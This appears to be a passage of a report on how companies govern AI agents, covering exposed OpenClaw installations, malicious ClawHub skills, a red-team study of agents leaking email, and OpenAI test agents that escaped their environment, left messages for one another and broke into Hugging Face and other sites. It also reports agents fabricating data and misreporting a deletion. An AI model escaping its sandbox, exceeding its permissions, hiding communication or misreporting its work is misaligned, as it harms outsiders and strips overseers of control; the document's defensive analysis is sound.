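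Users extend the agent with skills. A skill is a package built around a text file of instructions for a task, such as managing a calendar, and it may include programs. OpenClaw's public registry for skills is ClawHub. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority, so an installed skill can reach everything the agent can.

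OpenClaw appeals to staff because it can do routine tasks for them. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, who works for the security company Bitsight, imagines a Monday morning on which the agent reports that it has freed disk space on a test server, installed a new version of the software, answered some emails and booked a table for dinner. To do this, it needs access to the server, the inbox and the calendar. Cruz also lists ready-made connections to Gmail, GitHub, Trello and Notion, which many people use at work.

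In the invoice example, three teams each approved one permission. An employee who installs OpenClaw can give it access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out in one afternoon, and no team reviews any of it. Unlike those teams, the employee sees the whole combination, but may know nothing about prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because they combine untrusted content, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access, which are "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing".

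### Exposed installations

OpenClaw's control page normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many people wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, so they opened the page to the internet. Cruz found that some ran a forwarding program that made outside requests look local, while others switched off a check on which devices could connect. OpenClaw required a password or token but accepted the single letter "a" as one.

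Several companies scanned the internet for these pages. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 on 31 January. Cruz counted more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and considered 63 per cent of the deployments it observed vulnerable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the number of exposed systems kept growing, whereas scans for a flaw usually find fewer over time as people repair their systems.

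None of these figures measures break-ins, because an exposed page may still have a strong password. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations, about 1.4 per cent of the total, to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

It is also unclear how many installations were related to work. Cruz traced most of them to the technology sector, which includes hosting companies that rent servers to private individuals. Others were in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, which suggests some were running inside company networks.

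### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers could also persuade users to install a harmful skill, which didn't require finding an exposed page. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (12 per cent) were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi considered 824 of them (about 8 per cent) malicious.

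The instructions in most of these skills required the user or the agent to first install another program, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Many skills were aimed at cryptocurrency traders, but 17 of the malicious skills in Koi's first count were advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar office services.

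Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so users could not rely on popularity as a sign of safety.

Other counts are much lower. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16 per cent. Scanners also differ in what they flag as malicious. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), three scanning tools examined 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80 per cent were flagged by only one tool, and 0.69 per cent were flagged by all three.

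An employee who installs ten skills at random has about a 57 per cent chance of installing at least one malicious skill if 8 per cent of skills are malicious (1 − 0.92^10), but a chance of under 2 per cent if 0.16 per cent are. The higher figure probably describes ClawHub in February 2026 better, because Koi checked that registry itself at the time, whereas the lower figure covers several registries and is based on a stricter test.

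### What OpenClaw's developers have fixed

After the February findings, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with its own tool, ClawScan. In June it added a scanner from NVIDIA and a card for each skill that describes what the skill does and where it came from.

These checks helped but had gaps. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One contained the familiar fake requirement, yet ClawHub's automated audit had passed it. Another included 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. A third sent users who asked for financial advice to links that earned its publisher a commission. This is hard for a malware scanner to catch because the harm is in the advice. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. Stricter scanning can also flag harmless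 skills. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger says that around 460 appeals in a single month came from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

The developers have also repaired the agent itself, removing the option to run it without a password or token and fixing faults in its login, sandbox and approval steps. Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The project published 535 of them, nearly five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. An IT department can't check whether an installation has the repairs if it doesn't know the installation exists.

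In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw. It confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the developers fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising an August article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 by default stored secrets unencrypted and left its new sandbox for untrusted code switched off. OpenClaw is safer than it was in January, but users who accept the defaults may not get all of the protection.

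### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

Even an agent with no malicious skills can give away its owner's data. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents separate virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

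In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner claimed to have an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text, the agent supplied nine unrelated emails in full.

Another agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked it to forward the same email, it sent the whole message, including the number, bank account details and medical details. The refusal seems to have depended on how the researcher phrased the request. A control that recognised the email as confidential would have blocked both requests.

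In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some discussion, it reset its own mail program, which cut off its access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to set up the agent's mail again.

Shapira and colleagues give no failure rates for the experiment, because they were looking for examples of what could go wrong. They also describe attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge emails.

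Steinberger objects that the researchers switched off OpenClaw's guardrails, gave the agents broad control of their machines and then presented the results as if ordinary users would see the same. He says he designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. Shapira and colleagues say they placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so the objection is fair for the cases that involved control of the machine, but it is weaker for the email cases. An employee can keep other people out of the chat with an agent, but an agent that answers work email will receive messages from strangers, which makes the rule of one trusted person per agent difficult to keep in an office.

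### How a company finds agents it did not approve

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer from the invoice example installs OpenClaw to handle supplier email. The company can look for it in several places.

| Record | What it may reveal | What it misses | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device records | OpenClaw installed on a company laptop | Private computers and rented servers | IT |
| Token grants | An outside application with access to work email or files | Agents that use a copied key or a browser already logged in | IT, or an identity team within security |
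| Network traffic | Connections to model providers, ClawHub or unfamiliar servers | Traffic that never crosses the company's network | Security |
| Spending | Model subscriptions and rented servers | Private cards, free services and small sums | Finance |

If the clerk runs the agent on a rented server, there may be no trace of it on the laptop or the office network. Cruz mentions servers that cost $5, an expense few finance departments would question. The only evidence could be the token that gives the agent access to the work mailbox. If a colleague runs OpenClaw on a company laptop, in a browser already logged in to the company's systems, there may be no token grant, but the device records will show it.

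Network traffic is also useful after an agent has been found. Unit 42 recommends comparing the outside servers that a skill contacts with those listed in its documentation, since an undocumented server is a reason to investigate.

Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how many agents are on neither. If one list has *a* agents, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, an estimate of the total is

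N ≈ (a × b) ÷ m.

IT and security can estimate the total number of agents by comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. In a hypothetical example, IT finds 40 agents in its device records and security finds 30 in its network logs, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 100 agents. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 remain unknown. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of appearing on the other. That is doubtful here because both lists miss agents on rented servers, so the true total is probably higher. Neither team could make even this rough estimate from its own list alone.

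The inventory should record who runs each agent, where it runs, which accounts it uses, what data it can reach and how to stop it. IT and security can supply most of this. The data team is better placed to say which of the 58 agents to deal with first, because agents that read sensitive data, such as supplier bank details, matter more. Stopping an agent requires revoking its access tokens as well as deleting the program.

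### How many security chiefs know where their agents are

Okta surveyed 306 CISOs and other security executives and finalised the data in June 2026. Of these, 47 per cent were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment, 46 per cent that they could control what those agents access, and 45 per cent that they could authorise individual actions. Fewer than 30 per cent strongly agreed with such statements.

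Okta benefits commercially when these numbers look bad. The sample is also too small to separate the three figures, since each would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points even if Okta had chosen respondents at random. The UK and Japan supplied 58 per cent of the respondents, while the US supplied only about 43 people. The survey measured executives' confidence, not what they knew. German respondents were the most confident about their oversight, yet 58 per cent of them placed their company in one of the two least mature categories. The real share of companies with a complete inventory could well be below 47 per cent.

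The answers about obstacles are more relevant to how teams work together. Lack of visibility was the most common obstacle, at 48 per cent, followed by limited budgets and staff at 39 per cent and silos between AI and security teams at 33 per cent. A fifth of the organisations left each agent to the team that had deployed it. These findings give some support to a joint inventory, but Okta did not test whether companies that had one found more agents.

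A briefing described in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reported similar findings. Only 21 per cent of executives said they could see everything their agents could access and do, and one in five organisations reported a breach linked to unauthorised AI use. The breach figure also covers chatbots, so it probably overstates the harm from agents like OpenClaw.

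### Banning agents or offering an approved one

Many companies responded with bans. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), from the Slovenian technology press, reports that large numbers of IT departments began banning it. Neither gives a count or names a company. Lin was also announcing a version for businesses, although the admission about bans is unflattering to OpenClaw.

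OpenClaw's security record in early 2026 is a good reason to ban it. A company that blocked it in February avoided the worst period for malicious skills and gave up a tool that was only three months old. A ban is also quick to impose, and IT can enforce much of it alone by stopping employees from connecting unapproved applications to work accounts.

The usual objection to bans is that they lead employees to hide their use of agents. Okta makes this argument, and LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, an advice article for French CISOs, suggests that employees may adopt OpenClaw whether or not the CISO approves. This is plausible because an employee who can't install an agent on a laptop can rent a server, where the company will find it harder to detect. But neither source measures how often bans have this effect. In Okta's survey, 35 per cent of respondents usually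 blocked unapproved AI and 29 per cent brought it under the company's controls, but the published results don't compare the amount of hidden use in the two groups afterwards.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) is the best evidence that a company can keep OpenClaw under control. It describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company over 90 days. An automated audit found 12 keys exposed in one agent's startup file, and another agent's credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed these and two other serious problems. In Maiti's design, a separate program holds the keys so that the agent never sees them, and each agent can contact only an approved list of outside services. Maiti works in security at the company and also runs a security firm, and the paper doesn't compare the agents with a similar group that lacked these protections. The audit is still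 a useful warning, because it found exposed keys in agents the company had approved.

OpenClaw Enterprise, which Lin announced in September 2026, is meant to make such controls easier to obtain. It is free, and Red Hat and OpenAI are piloting it. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that the company's agent can trace a fault, write a fix and merge it into the code. That would save a lot of time, but it also gives the agent a lot of authority. At the announcement, Lin considered the software ready for internal pilots, with a full release due later that year.

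For most companies, banning employees from connecting self-installed agents to work accounts seems the right first step. The inventory can then show which tasks employees wanted the agents for. A company with the engineers to maintain something like Maiti's controls could offer an approved agent for those tasks. A small company probably can't maintain such controls, and would do better to keep the ban and use a simpler assistant with narrow permissions. IT can impose most of a ban by itself, but an approved agent for supplier email needs the same jointly written rules as the invoice agent.

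## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A company can know about every agent it runs and still fail to stop one in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set up the agents itself and was monitoring their environment. Some staff had noticed strange behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and security staff had since investigated twice. The case illustrates how a warning can get lost inside a company and why decision rights matter. A decision right is the recognised authority of a person or team to approve, restrict or stop an agent.

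The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To measure its models' full capability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

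Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The break-in didn't improve the test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed the grading required more.

### Who knew what, and when

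| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call response staff | A security alert came from a hacking test whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
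| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of that service, which had stopped working the night before | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI | The known ways in were blocked | It resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
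| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had broken in, but its operator was unknown | It disclosed the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, one of its suppliers, had suffered a breach | It asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | A new alert led back to the hacking test | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
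| 20 July | Both companies | The credentials in their two investigations matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, without knowing that its own agents were the intruders. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that they had already been cancelled in response to the breach at Hugging Face.

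### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board before the response on 5 July, one in late May and the other on 27 June. Yet OpenAI admits that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

The decision of 27 June is understandable. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so it will set off security alerts. The on-call staff traced the alert to a known test, which seemed to explain it, but this did not tell them whether the activity was within the test's limits. The researchers who designed the test would have known that its agents were supposed to work separately. The team from late May could have added that agents had worked together before and had got onto the internet.

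The responders on 5 July did more. They took the service offline, removed a credential that many of the test agents had shared, blocked the known weak points and told the software's developer about the flaw. These were good repairs, but the responders treated the incident as a break-in to one service and left the agents unchanged, with the same unsolvable tasks. By 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The hypothetical company that restored its supplier database but left the invoice agent running made much the same mistake.

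The delay also mattered because the research model was still being trained in May and June, partly while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for similar shortcuts, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as one training run progressed. Pausing in late May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to behave this way in July.

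All three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. If alerts were equally likely on any day, the chance of this would be about 2 per cent ((2/7)^3), although it is usually possible to find some pattern in three dates. An on-call engineer at a weekend has fewer colleagues to ask whether something similar has happened before, but staffing may not have affected the decisions.

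Staff at an AI company see agents do odd things all the time, and most of these probably come to nothing, so it would be unfair to judge the staff here entirely by what happened next. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the dates support that.

Outsiders have been unable to check much of this account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the observation in May, the decision of 27 June and the response of 5 July. In a September commentary, Fortune (2026) also asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs of the agents' activity. What the account does cover is probably accurate, since it is unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody independent has established why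 the late-May warning went no further.

The incident is stronger evidence than the earlier cases that each team may hold only part of the information. OpenAI's report makes a similar point about agents, which can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions in ways that nobody notices when assessing each one separately. But at OpenAI, the information was split mainly between security staff and the researchers who understood the agents. A data team would have had little to add in June, so the case better supports bringing together security and whoever runs the agents than bringing in all three executives.

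Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). For example, OpenAI's infrastructure staff could have replaced the shared credential with separate ones without consulting anybody about how language models behave. However, the agents found new routes after the repairs of early July, so relying on any single control of this kind would be risky.

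### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the perspective of the company that was breached. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the company noticed the intrusion by connecting several signals. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. It blocked the intruder's way in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement.

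The intruder's log held more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face gave the whole log to AI analysis agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack material, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Because it ran the model on its own servers, the credentials in the log also stayed inside the company.

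Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it. This is sensible, but the security team can't arrange it alone. Security can test a model on old attack logs, but IT has to provide servers powerful enough to run it. The data team also needs to say in advance which logs may go to an outside provider, so that nobody has to settle this during a break-in. A small company that can't afford the servers could at least send its usual provider a sample of attack data beforehand to see whether the provider's filters block it.

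The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It had published its findings within days, before it knew who was responsible. It had evidence pointing to OpenAI, including the name of an internal OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without the company's call.

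### OpenAI's new rules for pausing

OpenAI concluded that agent misbehaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. CyberScoop reports its finding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend, as of security. In the August report, OpenAI promised to change its incident response plan in four ways. It would:

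- define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently
- set out how an alert or an employee's concern reaches the right people
- specify which teams must take part in the response, including safety and security
- settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

These were plans in August, and the report does not say which person or team would make the decisions. The list matches the failures fairly well. On 5 July, the third item would have involved people who understood the agents. The fourth includes approving a restart, which may be the most useful part, because OpenAI had taken the compromised service offline and then resumed testing too soon.

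The most specific change concerns alerts. OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that examine the text in which a model reasons, along with the actions it takes. The process works as follows:

1. A monitor flags worrying activity, and the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page the staff on call at any hour. They may end the experiment immediately.
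3. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need proof that the alert was false before letting the test continue. This is an improvement because staff usually know too little early in an incident to prove anything, and the test would then stop by default.

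An hour could pass between the first flag and the pause, but a pause within that time would probably have prevented most of the harm, even if the alert had come only after the break-in began. The agents took more than 11 hours to get from extracting the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers to running their own code there. In an hour, they could still have carried out about 350 of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, assuming the events were spread evenly over two days.

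OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the test continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A better monitor would have made little difference if staff had responded the same way. The rule about pausing therefore seems more valuable than the monitor, although it also has weaknesses.

The word "false" is open to interpretation. The alert of 27 June was correct, since the agents were doing what the tool had detected. Staff could still have called it false, reasoning that a hacking test is bound to set off such alerts. To prevent this, the rule would have to define a false alert by whether the activity was within the test's limits, which the researchers are best placed to judge.

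Another is the number of alerts. Staff who get too many will be tempted to dismiss them without checking them properly, as with approval requests.

The monitors may also become less reliable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI researchers had warned that the company's new model, Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A rule that begins with an alert does not take effect if the monitor misses the behaviour.

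In September, OpenAI added a procedure that might have helped the team from late May. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled, they can take it to senior leaders. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies may take longer, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could still fall outside these deadlines.

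### How far this applies to ordinary companies

Few companies run hacking tests on unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI stresses this difference from ordinary business use and supports the point with an experiment run after the incident, which measured how often models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. The report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another. OpenAI also tested a reviewing model, which checks risky tool calls before the agent makes them, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

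A 100-fold reduction gives companies a good reason to leave these protections on, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If, hypothetically, agents attacked outside systems in 20 per cent of test runs without the protections, they would still do so in 0.2 per cent of runs with them, or two in every 1,000. The rate for office work should be much lower, since nobody is asking the agent to hack anything, but a company with thousands of employees may run a great many tasks.

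The result also applies to OpenAI's own instructions and software. A company that builds an agent directly on the model writes its own instructions, and a short, general prompt may be closer to the research setup that OpenAI used for comparison, so the company shouldn't assume it gets the full reduction. Its developers could ask OpenAI which parts of the setup made the difference, and its security team could test the finished agent for the same behaviour.

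The early warning signs are more relevant to ordinary work than the hacking test is. In May, before the message board existed, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the restrictions to get them. The first message on the board came from an agent that needed a missing file. Companies unintentionally give agents impossible tasks like these every day, because links break and permissions expire. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, found cheating outside hacking tests more concerning because it suggested a deeper problem.

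Other cases OpenAI disclosed on 16 September also resemble office work. Fried and Sabin describe a model that couldn't retrieve some earnings data. It searched public code for exposed keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made up the figures. In another case, agents working together were told to use only local files but put a workbook on public file-hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it. A company would regard that as a data leak whatever the agents' reasons. It could reduce the risk by telling agents to stop and report when they can't complete a task, and by limiting which outside sites they can contact in case they don't follow that instruction.

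### Later reports of agents in outside systems

Reports of similar incidents followed the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. Two weeks later, the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare Statistics Portal, a website connected with the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached public and non-public files in June. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

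Accounts differ on what the agent obtained. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall) refers to health care records, while *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) refers to healthcare statistics. The difference matters to patients, and the portal's name suggests that Kobie's description is closer. Australia complained mainly that OpenAI took months to tell the government. The breach happened between the first warning inside OpenAI in late May and the repairs of early July, so an earlier pause might have prevented it too.

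Hall reports that the agent in the Australian case was also taking part in an internal test, so the breach is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its products are much safer than its test setups. However, neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had deployed the agents that attacked them, so even a company that configures its own agents perfectly has to defend itself against other organisations' agents.

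In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The unnamed sources included failed attempts in this total and said that some of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it could complete the task only by escaping. At that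 rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

The total is therefore a poor guide to how likely a company's own agent is to misbehave. But some incidents happened outside laboratories, according to the same sources. The number of organisations OpenAI has warned is a better measure of the effect on outsiders. The company had notified dozens by 25 September and more than 100 by 1 October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. For some of them, the only harm may have been an unwanted message on a website.

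According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI said it had found 53 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, but some images were still online at the time of the disclosure. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. Business data is excluded from training by default, unless an administrator opts in. An IT administrator can change that setting quickly, but the data team should decide whether customer records may be used for training. Companies may want to check whether an administrator has already opted in without that decision being made.

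Mills reports that by late September, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI also told Mills that it had first seen the July incident mainly as a cybersecurity breach, and only later as part of a wider pattern in how its models handled difficult tasks. This helps to explain the repairs of early July, because people who think they are dealing with a breach look for the way in and close it.

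### A pause rule for the invoice agent

A company without OpenAI's staff can still copy the rule about pausing. Suppose that the invoice agent starts saving supplier details in a shared folder, and an alert reaches the IT engineer on duty. If *p* is the chance that something is seriously wrong, *H* the harm if the agent continues and *C* the cost of pausing it, then pausing is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

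If a day's pause costs $1,500 in clerks' time and a leaked supplier list would cost $300,000, the engineer should pause the agent when the chance of a leak is above 0.5 per cent. Most people would guess that an unexplained alert carries at least that much risk. The calculation is different for an agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running, because a pause there might do more harm than the fault.

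The engineer probably doesn't know these figures. The finance department knows what a pause costs, the data team has the best idea of what the supplier list is worth to a thief, and security can estimate how often such alerts turn out to be real. They can't work this out in the middle of the night, so they need to agree on the rule when they approve the agent. For most invoice agents, the rule could simply be that the engineer on duty may suspend the agent without asking anyone, and that the system suspends it automatically if nobody responds within 30 minutes.

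Restarting an agent needs more thought than pausing it, because the cause of the problem may still be there. Before the restart, somebody should ask the clerks, IT and security whether they have seen the agent do anything similar. At OpenAI, asking this on 6 July could have alerted the people leading the response to the May and June warnings.

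## Government guidance and a toolkit written by CISOs

OpenAI wrote its rules for pausing agents after its own agents had broken into another company. Government agencies and security chiefs published a good deal of guidance in 2026 that other companies can start from. They mostly explain what a company should decide and leave open who should decide it, although one would expect them to call for security, IT and data teams to decide together if agents really require that.

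The most authoritative document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, and with the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the first guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

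The agencies' main advice is stricter than most companies' practice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot would be hard to fit under this rule because it searches an employee's confidential mail and files. The agencies also suggest asking whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the company could drop the task.

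### Five categories of risk

Privilege risks come from how much an agent is allowed to do. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies' recommendations include just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. The agent would receive a credential when it had a payment to approve and lose it afterwards, so an attacker who compromised the tool would usually have no payment access to inherit.

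Design and configuration risks arise from how a company builds and sets up the system. An agent might check its authorisation when it starts and then rely on that result all day, even after someone has withdrawn the permission. The agencies recommend checking every request as it arrives, at one central point that applies the company's current rules.

Behavioural risks arise when an agent acts in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case from August 2026, in which an assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action,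 and say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised companies to have a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. For example, one agent can produce a false claim, a second can accept it as true, and a third can act on it. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that a failure in one does not spread to the others.

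Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action or who should answer for it. If three agents each handle part of a payment and the payment is wrong, the explanation may be scattered across several logs. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. This log is of little use if an agent uses a person's login. In a comment to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) compared this practice to giving someone else your password. It said its members had seen the practice at private equity firms, with AI assistants that had access to email and shared documents.

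The categories overlap. The agencies illustrate behavioural risk with an agent that installs software updates and also deletes the firewall's logs because a malicious insider asks it to. This is at least as much a privilege problem, since the agent had permission to write almost anywhere. If a company gave each category to a different team, it would probably have the same gaps it has now.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also support part of the claim about combinations. They write that agent risks often come from "interactions between components rather than isolated flaws", and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis. Users of this method start with the losses they want to avoid and work back to the decisions and controls that could allow those losses, which may lie in several parts of a company. The agencies see many incidents, so their opinion is informed, but their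 scenarios are invented and they give no figures on how often combinations cause losses.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the agencies list as further reading. Much of it covers the same ground as their guidance, such as misuse of privileges and failures that spread between agents. But it has separate entries for two attacks that the agencies barely discuss. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in what an agent stores between tasks. The harm may come weeks later, when nobody connects it with the attack. The other attack exploits people's trust in agents, for example when a deceived agent presents a fraudulent payment to its approver as routine. This gap is important because the agencies rely so heavily on human approval. OWASP's list has no entry for accountability,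 so a company would benefit from reading both.

### What is binding

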